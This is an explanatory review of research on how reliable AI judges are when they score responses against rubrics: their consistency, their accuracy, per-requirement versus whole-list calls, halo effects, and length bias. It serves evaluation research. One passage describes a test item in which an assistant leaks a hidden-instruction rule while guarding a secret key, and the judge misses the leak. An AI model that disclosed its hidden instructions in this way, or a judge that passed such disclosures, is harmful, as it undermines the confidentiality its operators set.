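The same judge can also give different verdicts when it is run again. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but the companies' servers introduce small differences from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini's verdict on one of the 29 questions still changed half the time.

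*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often judges choosing between two whole responses changed their verdicts over ten runs at temperature 0. Two runs gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and 5.3% of the time on AlpacaEval, which has more general ones. The verdict never changed for most comparisons but changed often for a minority.

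The best data on repeated verdicts for separate requirements come from coding. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) scored patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. An AI agent first explored the program and wrote about ten weighted yes/no criteria for the task. GPT-5.4 then checked the patch against all the criteria in one call. It judged each of 400 patches, covering 100 tasks, five times, without changing the criteria between runs.

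On 4.8% of the items, at least one of the five verdicts differed from the others. Five runs have more chances to disagree than two, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 4.9% above. When an item's verdicts split four to one, two randomly chosen runs will disagree 40% of the time, and when they split three to two, 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen runs would therefore disagree on between 1.9% and 2.9% of all items, about half the rate for whole-response comparisons. The tasks and judges were different, so this is only a rough indication that item verdicts are steadier.

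When the researchers combined the verdicts into scores, 275 of the 400 patches got the same score in all five runs, and the average standard deviation was 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. When they set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to medium, it used about ten times as many tokens, and the share of items with changed verdicts rose to 6.9%. The extra reasoning may have made it more accurate, but they didn't measure that.

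How clearly the items are written probably matters. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which introduced the method that Gerek and colleagues adapted, also had a judge give each verdict five times. The verdicts changed on 2 of 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9 of 100 written by Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model. Verdicts also change on borderline cases. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev, their judge that returns only probabilities, five times on one data set, and 2.9% of its yes/no verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item where Jev's average probability of a "yes" was between 40% and 60%. GPT-5.6 Luna, using graded scales instead of yes/no, repeated its rating on only 71 of 82 items.

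Adding up the verdicts can make repeated scores almost identical. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge marked 435 geometry exams four times on 28 yes/no criteria. The reliability of a single run was 0.991, where 1 means every run gives each student the same mark. Averaging all four runs raised it to 0.998, a gain that hardly justifies four times the cost.

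*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs applies only to the prompt and model that produced them. A different judge, or the same judge with a reworded prompt, could give different scores just as consistently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out a similar limit in statistics that measure whether the items on a list go together. With one judge and one prompt, such a statistic describes the responses and the items, but it can't measure the judge's reliability because the data contain no other judge to compare it with.

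A judge that mostly ignores the criteria could still give consistent verdicts across repeated runs, and some judges may be doing this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with Llama. These were small models, and another small model had written the reversed criteria, so stronger judges may do much better.

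### Writing the list again

In all of these tests, the judge got the same list every time. Gerek and colleagues also had their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, write three separate lists for each of the 100 tasks. The instructions were identical, and the lists had almost the same average length (10.4 to 10.5 criteria), but the scores changed a lot more:

| | Same list, judged again | New list |
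| --- | --- | --- |
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

On average, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 between two lists, so a score of 0.80 could easily have been 0.69 or 0.91 if the agent had written its list on another occasion. Averaging five runs of the judge on the same list would reduce the variation between runs from 0.020 to about 0.009, but it wouldn't reduce the larger variation between lists. Averaging the scores from three separate lists would reduce that variation from 0.081 to about 0.047, if the lists' errors are independent.

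The effect was much smaller on results averaged over many tasks. Gerek and colleagues measured how often a patch that passed the program's tests scored higher than one that failed them, counting ties as half. The three sets of lists gave 84%, 84% and 82%, although results for individual tasks often changed. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found similar stability when it repeated its whole procedure for deriving criteria from human preferences. Over five repetitions, accuracy on benchmarks of response quality had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A benchmark with hundreds of lists can therefore give a fairly steady ranking even if any one list is a poor basis for judging a single response.

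How much the lists' contents change is less clear. *RubricRM* (2026) had a model write five lists for each request to create or edit an image. The lists' criteria had average similarity scores of 0.76 for creating images and 0.80 for editing them, so they overlapped substantially. But in Gerek and colleagues' experiment, the scores changed even though the lists had the same length and nearly the same balance between types of criteria. A few different items are enough to change the score when each list has only about ten.

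Those experiments repeat the work of one list writer, and changing the writer may matter more. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that an earlier study, GER-Eval, found one model's lists to be consistent with each other but considerably different from other models' lists. Averaging over 1,000 conversations would cancel most of the random differences between lists, but not a preference present in all of one model's lists. The use of GPT-5.2 as the only list writer is therefore a bigger limitation of the Portuguese experiment than the choice of three judges.

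For instruction following, the evidence on how much checklists vary when they are rewritten is indirect. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists using six methods and found that the method affected how well judges matched people, but they did not repeat the same method. Checklists for explicit instructions may well vary less than those for code, because requirements such as "exactly ten reviews" are already in the request. The variation would then come mainly from how the checklist writer splits up these requirements and from any it adds.

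## How often are the separate verdicts right, and does it help to ask for them one at a time?

A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict on every run, so accuracy has to be tested separately from consistency. The best judges are about as accurate as careful human annotators on clearly worded requirements, but some widely used models do little better than guessing on requirements that other AI judges disagree on. Asking for each verdict in a separate call helps a lot in one benchmark but makes almost no difference in the broadest comparison. The results differ partly because of how researchers chose the test items.

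### Verdicts on disputed requirements

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts. For each verdict, the judge sees an instruction, a response and one requirement, and decides whether the response meets that requirement. The requirements come from six instruction-following benchmarks, including InFoBench and ComplexBench, and people wrote or checked all of them. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures are real model errors.

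AI judges supplied the labels in three steps:

1. Four "base judges" (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental DeepSeek V3.2) each judged a response's whole list of requirements in one call. The researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges then assessed each remaining requirement individually and explained their verdicts. If all four now agreed, their answer became the label and the item joined the Easy subset (2,034 items).
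3. For the rest, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations and gave their own verdicts. If they agreed, the item joined the Hard subset (1,452 items). If they didn't, the researchers discarded it.

Two people labelled a random sample of 160 items and agreed with the AI labels on 85% of them (kappa 0.70). So about one label in seven is wrong or debatable, and probably more in the Hard subset.

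| Balanced accuracy | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o's results are worrying, given how many benchmarks have used it as their judge. But the Hard scores aren't a fair ranking. o3 has an advantage because it helped to set the labels. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are at a disadvantage because the Hard subset contains only items on which the base judges disagreed twice. On each item, at least one of the four base judges must have been wrong, so if they all repeated their earlier verdicts, their average score couldn't exceed 75%. Gemini 3 Pro took no part in the labelling,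 so its 83% is better evidence that a strong judge can handle these cases.

Neither subset shows how often a judge is right in everyday use, because Pan and colleagues started from 20,685 requirements and discarded every one on which the judges agreed immediately. A judge that scores 56% on the Hard subset could still get most ordinary verdicts right.

The researchers also broke down four judges' results by type of requirement, across both subsets. The judges' average accuracy was lowest on whether the response completed the task (75%), kept to a persona (76%), met general standards of quality (76%) and stayed on topic (77%). People could reasonably disagree about many of these items, such as whether a response sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Format requirements (78%) were also slightly harder than average, although code can check many of them. Accuracy varied more between judges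 than between types of requirement. For example, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time on whether things appeared in the right order, while gpt-oss-120b was right 95% of the time.

### Later judges and less selective tests

Judges look much more accurate when researchers don't select test cases for disagreement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 item verdicts. About two thirds concern long research reports, and the rest concern records of AI agents working on code. Many of the coding requirements are instructions the agent had to follow, such as a project's rules. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

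| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the annotators' own answers helped determine the final labels. The judges also had an easier job than usual, because Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were subjective, ambiguous or made up of several conditions, and real lists contain many of these.

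The strongest judges' main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one condensed example, the requirement forbids an assistant to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passes it for protecting the key, which is a different requirement.

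A judge's strictness can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records and too permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was permissive on both. A stricter prompt didn't reliably help. On a sample of the coding items, telling the judge to pass only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. That sample probably contained only about 30 violations, so a handful of verdicts could account for much of either change.

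A second judge can catch the first one's errors only if the two make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Rao and Callison-Burch found much less variety in errors. When Jev, their judge that returns only probabilities, was confidently wrong on graded criteria, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. However, confident errors are an extreme sample, and the two studies used different tasks.

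Asking the same judge several times also has limited value. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over three to five runs brought most of the available improvement. Some judges are so consistent that a vote would change few of their verdicts. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts on professional tasks agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

### When "partly" is an option

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench but allows three answers: yes, partial and no. A small open model responded to 141 instructions, and people labelled all 653 requirements. Three annotators independently labelled the requirements for a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.88).

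People answered "yes" on 555 requirements, "no" on 65 and "partial" on 33. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore be 85.0% accurate. The researchers tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, which gave 11 sets of results. Accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 85.8%, and only three of the 11 were more accurate than always answering "yes".

Wrongly marking down requirements that a response has met lowers a judge's accuracy a lot when most requirements are met. GPT-5.2 without reasoning must have done this at least 49 times, because it made about 147 errors and only 98 requirements had a label other than "yes". Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here because it gives the three labels equal weight. It is the average of their F1 scores, each of which combines the share of a label's cases that the judge finds with the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct.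 All the judges did better on this measure than always saying "yes", which would score about 0.31. They scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest.

The judges did worst on requirements that were only partly met, which most of them labelled "yes" more often than "partial". InFoBench's scoring rules count a partly met requirement as a failure, so a judge that labels it "yes" would score models too high.

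The researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect the verdicts. They reordered or reformatted the prompt, and they paraphrased or rearranged the response, with people confirming that every label stayed the same. Changing the prompt altered 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and changing the response altered 3.6% to 7.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the figures were 6.2% and 4.0%. Two runs of that judge on an identical prompt differed on only 2.5% of verdicts, even with its randomness setting turned up, so repeated runs of one prompt understate how fragile the verdicts are. The prompt and response changes corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made correct ones wrong.

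Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but didn't always make their verdicts more consistent. With reasoning on, 14.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed at least once in five runs, up from 2.9% with it off.

### One call per requirement or one call for the list

All the judges in MCJudgeBench received the whole list of requirements in one call, as in Malaquias Junior and colleagues' Portuguese benchmark. Pan and colleagues compared that method with making a separate call for each requirement, using GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 32B on a sample of RubricEval's items. They tested both methods with and without "reasoning", meaning a written explanation before the verdict.

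| Balanced accuracy | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole list, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| Separate calls, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| Separate calls, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Both changes seem to help, and combining them helps most. But RubricEval includes only items on which whole-list judgments had disagreed, so at least one base judge had already got each item wrong in a whole-list call.

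This effect can be large. Suppose four judges each get 5% of verdicts wrong with either method, and they err independently of one another. Each judge's errors fall on different items under the two methods but recur when it repeats the same method. If researchers keep only the items on which the whole-list verdicts disagreed, each judge will be wrong on about 27% of them when it judges the whole list and on 5% when it judges each requirement separately. Separate calls would appear far more accurate on these items, even though the two methods are equally accurate overall.

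The Easy subset has a second bias, because its labels are the unanimous verdicts from separate calls. GPT-4.1 was one of the judges that supplied them, so its separate verdicts were partly being compared with themselves. The results with reasoning fit this explanation:

| Advantage of separate calls, in points | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy subset | 16.0 | 10.8 |
| Hard subset | 4.2 | 5.2 |

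The Hard subset is a fairer test, because the base judges disagreed on those items under both methods. Separate calls still did better overall there, but three of the eight comparisons with reasoning were exceptions. Both judges did better with the whole list on instructions that came with a system prompt, and GPT-4.1 also did better with it on instructions with several dependent parts. These exceptions contradict Pan and colleagues' statement that the pattern holds for every type of instruction on both subsets.

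Another of their experiments avoids the selection problem. Three judges scored one model's responses to CFBench, a Chinese instruction-following benchmark. When the judges checked the whole list of requirements in one call without reasoning, the share marked as met ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With reasoning and a separate call for each requirement, the range was 62% to 74%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to 12. This is good evidence that combining separate calls with reasoning brings judges closer together, but there were no human labels to show whether they were also getting closer to the right answer.

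Rao and Callison-Burch ran the broadest comparison. Three recent, fairly cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged about 5,000 items from nine data sets with both methods. Disagreement between judges played no part in choosing the items. The results make 27 comparisons:

| Accuracy with the whole list, compared with separate calls | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Equivalent, within a margin of 5 points | 16 |
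| Inconclusive | 7 |
| Significantly better | 2 |
| Significantly worse | 2 |

Only the two improvements remained significant after the main correction for making 27 comparisons. Both were on essays by language learners, which the judges had been grading too harshly. Those two judges gave slightly higher scores when they saw all the criteria together, so the improvement may have little to do with how well they read the essays.

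Most of the data sets use graded scales and don't test instruction following. The two that use only yes/no criteria are closer to decomposed judges, although they cover chemistry answers and medical conversations. All six comparisons on these two sets gave equivalent results, and the largest difference was 2.2 points in favour of the whole list. The chemistry lists averaged about seven items, but the medical ones averaged only two, so their items had little chance to interfere with one another.

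The choice of method changed many individual verdicts without making them better or worse overall. Between 12% and 24% of verdicts differed between the two methods, depending on the judge, whereas repeating the whole-list call changed only 7% to 14%. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* shows the same pattern. When Qwen3 32B judged medical conversations, 89% of individual verdicts matched between the two methods, but every verdict matched in only 36% of cases. The lists had up to ten items, and if mismatches fell at random, a ten-item list would match completely only about 31% of the time.

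Nor were the separate verdicts clearly more accurate. The study used GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference and found these levels of agreement with them:

| Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Separate calls | Whole list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

The two smallest models did better with the whole list. GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference, but these figures are evidence against assuming that a verdict given in isolation is correct. Related items can help a judge work out what a vague requirement means. In the hotel example, a judge asked only whether "the summary has two sentences" might not know which part of the response is the summary.

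The case for separate calls is strongest for long outputs. Peng and colleagues found that putting several requirements in one call had only small and mixed effects when judges checked research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On coding records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, all six judges they tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points, once a call contained four or five requirements. The evidence for one requirement may be scattered across dozens of steps, and a judge searching for five things at once can easily miss some. This test used the same small sample of violations as the one with strict prompts, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

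For a typical instruction with a response of a page or two, asking for each verdict in a separate call probably improves a current judge's accuracy by a few points at most. The 12-point gap in RubricEval is too large an estimate, and neither of the models that produced the method's main results was built to reason at length before answering.

### The halo effect

The usual argument for separate calls comes from research on the halo effect in human raters, where an overall impression or one striking feature influences the ratings of individual features. For example, a teacher who finds an essay charming may give it a higher mark for spelling. *Autorubric* (2026), a software toolkit for decomposed judging, sends each requirement to each judge in a separate call, partly to reduce this risk.

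AI judges are also vulnerable because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. If its first verdict on the hotel reviews is a harsh "no", that verdict influences the second.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT models rated several qualities of a summary in one answer, later scores followed earlier ones too closely. Changing coherence's place in the order also changed how the models rated it. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on responses to prompts with images, GPT-4o got worse on every measure when it compared two responses on all criteria in one pass. The study attributes this to the judge becoming more likely to favour the same response on every criterion, despite an explicit instruction to treat each one independently.

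Measuring a halo effect is difficult because good work tends to be good in several ways. If a judge gives the same essays high marks for both grammar and vocabulary, the marks may be accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured how strongly the trait scores were still correlated after allowing for the essays' real quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 AI judges, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49, about the same as for the human raters with the strongest halo. But the same human raters' correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analysed together with the AI judges. The study concludes that comparisons across different analyses cannot be interpreted, including the one it had planned in advance.

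Other evidence suggests that strong halo effects aren't inevitable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did and far more sharply than crowd workers did.

Asking for several verdicts in one call can also make the scores diverge. In an example from the rubric-interference study, Qwen3 14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it rated them separately. When it rated them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. A halo effect would have moved both scores in the same direction, so "interference" is the better general term.

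Separate calls stop one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge's impression of the response can still influence each verdict. For example, a judge asked only whether each of ten hotel reviews is one sentence long still has to read the reviews, and their polish and charm could affect its answer.

### What the extra calls cost

Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls required 5,003 requests, compared with 1,021 for whole lists, or 4.9 times as many. The bills rose much less:

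| Judge | Whole lists | Separate calls | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.2 |

Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge has to consider and explain every verdict with either method. Some providers also charge less for text that repeats at the start of many requests. Rao and Callison-Burch put the requirement before the response, so this discount applied to little more than the fixed opening instructions. Putting the response first and the requirement last should extend the discount to the response.

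Separate calls add much more to the cost when the output is long. Checking ten requirements separately against a coding record of 49,400 tokens means processing nearly half a million tokens instead of about 50,000, so the judge's short explanations no longer account for most of the cost. Unfortunately, long outputs are also where separate calls seem to help most.

RubricEval's labelling procedure suggests a compromise in which several cheap judges go through the whole list first, and the extra money for separate calls is spent only on the requirements where they disagree. On a set of 506 contested items with human labels, the four base judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time.

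### How wrong verdicts affect the score

Small error rates add up quickly over a list of requirements. If a judge is right on 90% of verdicts and its errors are independent, it gets all six verdicts on a response right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With ten requirements, this falls to 35%. If errors tend to occur together, the judge gets every verdict right on more responses, but makes several errors on each of the others.

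A ratio such as DRFR can still be close to the truth, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Let *p* be the share of requirements that the responses really meet, *s* the share of those that the judge passes, and *v* the share of violations that it catches. The measured ratio is

*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)

Suppose the responses meet 80% of requirements, and the judge correctly passes 95% of those but catches only 70% of violations. Then the score is *m* = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, which is only two percentage points too high. But out of 100 requirements, the judge passes six that it should fail and fails four that it should pass. Someone using the verdicts to fix the responses would therefore miss six real faults, and four of the 18 reported failures would be false alarms.

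Errors by the same judge affect an all-or-nothing score much more. If the errors are independent, a flawless response to an instruction with six requirements passes only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and a response with exactly one violation passes 23% of the time.

These errors also make models look more alike. Rearranging the formula gives *m* = (1 − *v*) + *p*(*s* + *v* − 1), so the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by *s* + *v* − 1. Here that factor is 0.65, so a true lead of ten points shrinks to 6.5. The order stays the same as long as the judge is equally accurate on both models' responses.

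That condition may not hold. A second model might meet only 78% of requirements, but if its failures are harder to spot, the judge might catch half of its violations instead of 70%. Its measured score would then be 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.5, or 85%, which is higher than the better model's 82%. Adding more test items wouldn't correct the order, but checking a sample of the verdicts on each model by hand would. The sample gives estimates of *s* and *v*, which we can use to solve the formula for *p*. For the first model, (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65 gives the true 80%.

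## Which kind of judge is swayed more by length and style?

Judges that give one overall score often prefer long answers, and some people hoped that scoring each requirement separately would weaken this preference. No published study seems to have tested this on instruction following by changing only the length or style of the responses and scoring them with both methods. The closest studies, many of them on medical questions, suggest that scores based on separate requirements also rise with length. A longer response has more chances to include the required content.

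### When length and style should count

A judge has a length bias if it tends to reward extra length that doesn't serve the instruction, and a style bias if it tends to reward polish, headings or a confident tone that the user didn't need. Sometimes length or style should raise a score. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, a judge should mark down a two-line answer, and if a user asks for a warm letter, tone is one of the requirements.

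It is hard to tell whether a judge favors length or information, because longer responses usually contain more information. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a 2026 benchmark of chatbot verbosity, earlier researchers split a response's chance of winning a comparison into a part that depends on its length and a part that doesn't. They argued that longer responses win mostly because they contain more information. A judge may be right to prefer them for that reason, unless the user wanted something short.

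### How researchers measure the bias

One way to test whether length sways a judge is to pad a response without adding information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) does this by asking a model to add phrases that are on topic but redundant. If a judge then prefers the padded version, the preference can't be due to extra information.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) adds a second test, in which the shorter response is missing real content. A judge swayed only by length should choose the longer response in both tests, while one that judges content should choose it only in the second. Three of the five judges tended to prefer the padded version even though they could recognise missing content, choosing the complete response over the cut one 88% to 100% of the time. Claude slightly preferred the version without filler and chose the complete response 96% of the time, so the bias isn't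 universal among recent holistic judges.

Another method is to check how closely scores follow length across existing responses. This takes little effort, but the results are easy to misread. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human teachers' overall marks had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, and the AI judge's marks followed length less closely. On a second set of essays, marked on separate traits, the AI judge's correlation was 0.33, somewhat higher than the humans'. These results don't show that separate marks reduce length bias, because the two sets contained different essays and students with more to say often write more.

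Researchers can also make the responses equally long. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models revise their summaries until a program confirmed that they met a word target. Among comparisons that had a winner, the longer summary won about 74% before the revisions and about 57% after. The 74% figure overstates the bias, and the drop may too, because revising a summary to a set length also changes what it covers.

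Finally, researchers can pair a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. On LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, which do this, judges that compared general qualities separately did worse than judges that simply chose the better answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of solutions to school maths problems and tested five reward models, which are trained to give a response a single quality score. Four of them picked the right solution more often when it was the concise one. One of the four was 81% accurate when the right solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern (50% and 84%). So an overall score can be biased against length, at least on maths.

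### Two corrections for holistic judges

AlpacaEval shows how large the bias could be in earlier judges. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) asked the same models to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or in as much detail as possible.

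| Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), corrected | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Without the correction, Claude 2.1 could beat a concise GPT-4 Turbo just by going into more detail. The corrected rates come from a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

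P(model wins) = logistic(*a* + *φ* · tanh(Δ/*s*) + *d*)

*a* is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, *d* is how the two models compare on that particular instruction, and Δ is how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's. Dividing Δ by its standard deviation, *s*, puts the length differences on a common scale. *φ* measures how much length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than later ones. The logistic function turns the total into a probability.

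Dubois and colleagues correct a win rate by setting the length term to zero and recalculating it. For example, if *a* and *d* add up to 0 and the length term is 0.5, removing the length term lowers the model's chance of winning from 62% to 50%.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena voters may like long answers too, so a closer match with their votes doesn't mean the bias is gone.

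The regression can also attribute differences in quality to length. If a model cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly, its losses would look like an effect of length and the correction would cancel them. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of *φ* to discourage this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short responses from every model. If a model always writes long answers, there is no data on how it would do with shorter ones.

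WildBench uses a simpler rule in its pairwise version. If the winning response is only "slightly better" and is more than a set number of characters longer than the other, the win becomes a tie. Lin and colleagues tried several limits and chose 500 characters because it best matched human rankings. Adding the rule made little difference, as one correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.973 to 0.976 and another fell from 0.978 to 0.974. The rule doesn't apply to "much better" verdicts or to WildBench's 1 to 10 score.

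Lin and colleagues also argue that WildBench is robust to length bias, because Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote responses of almost equal length but ranked 33rd and 5th. That shows that factors other than length affect the ranking. To measure length bias, they would have needed to vary the length of one model's responses, as Dubois and colleagues did.

### Branch-Solve-Merge

The best-known claim that splitting up a judgment reduces length bias comes from *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023). The paper's judge first writes criteria for the question, such as clarity or relevance. It then scores the two responses together, using a separate call for each criterion, and combines the results by adding up the scores or asking the model for a final verdict. Most of these criteria are general qualities, so the method differs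 from checking an instruction's requirements one by one.

Saha and colleagues took the cases in which people preferred the shorter response and counted how often the judge didn't. These are the results for writing questions from MT-Bench:

| Judge model | One overall comparison | Branch-Solve-Merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% | 53.4% |
| Vicuna 33B | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.9% | 39.1% |
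| GPT-4 | 39.1% | 36.8% |

Llama 2 70B improved a lot, and it also improved in each of the seven other categories of question. GPT-4 apparently got only three more of the 133 cases right, since all the percentages in the table match whole numbers of cases out of 133.

Judging each criterion in a separate call seems to matter. When Llama 2 70B wrote criteria but judged them all in one call, its figure was 54.1%, almost the same as with no criteria. A majority vote over repeated overall comparisons lowered the figure to 48.1%, so some of the gain may come just from making more calls.

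A bigger problem is that this measure also counts mistakes that have nothing to do with length. A judge that chose at random would count as "biased" in half of these cases, so any improvement in general accuracy lowers the figure. Branch-Solve-Merge did make Llama 2 70B more accurate, raising its agreement with people on the writing questions from 0.43 to 0.55. Isolating length bias would also require the error rate when people preferred the *longer* response, where a judge biased toward length should make fewer mistakes.

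Saha and colleagues suggest that scoring each criterion separately helps reduce length bias because length becomes, at most, one criterion among several. This works only if length doesn't affect the other scores, and a long answer may also seem more complete, relevant and engaging. They acknowledge that length bias is hard to measure in isolation, partly because people tend to prefer longer answers too.

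### Exam answers graded against a rubric

A newer study, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026; not the Lin of WildBench), found no sign of length bias when judges used a written marking standard. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times. As a check, they also graded a blank answer sheet, which always got zero, and one containing the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

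Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, and each judge's median correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Claude and GPT had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868 out of 1), even though Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT's about 230. GPT's scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 depending on its reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they met more of the requirements in the marking standard.

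That is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't prove it. If Claude's answers were slightly worse in content and the judges rewarded their length, the two effects could have cancelled out. Padding the GPT answers would have been a more direct test. No human graded the answers, so there is no independent measure of which model deserved the higher score.

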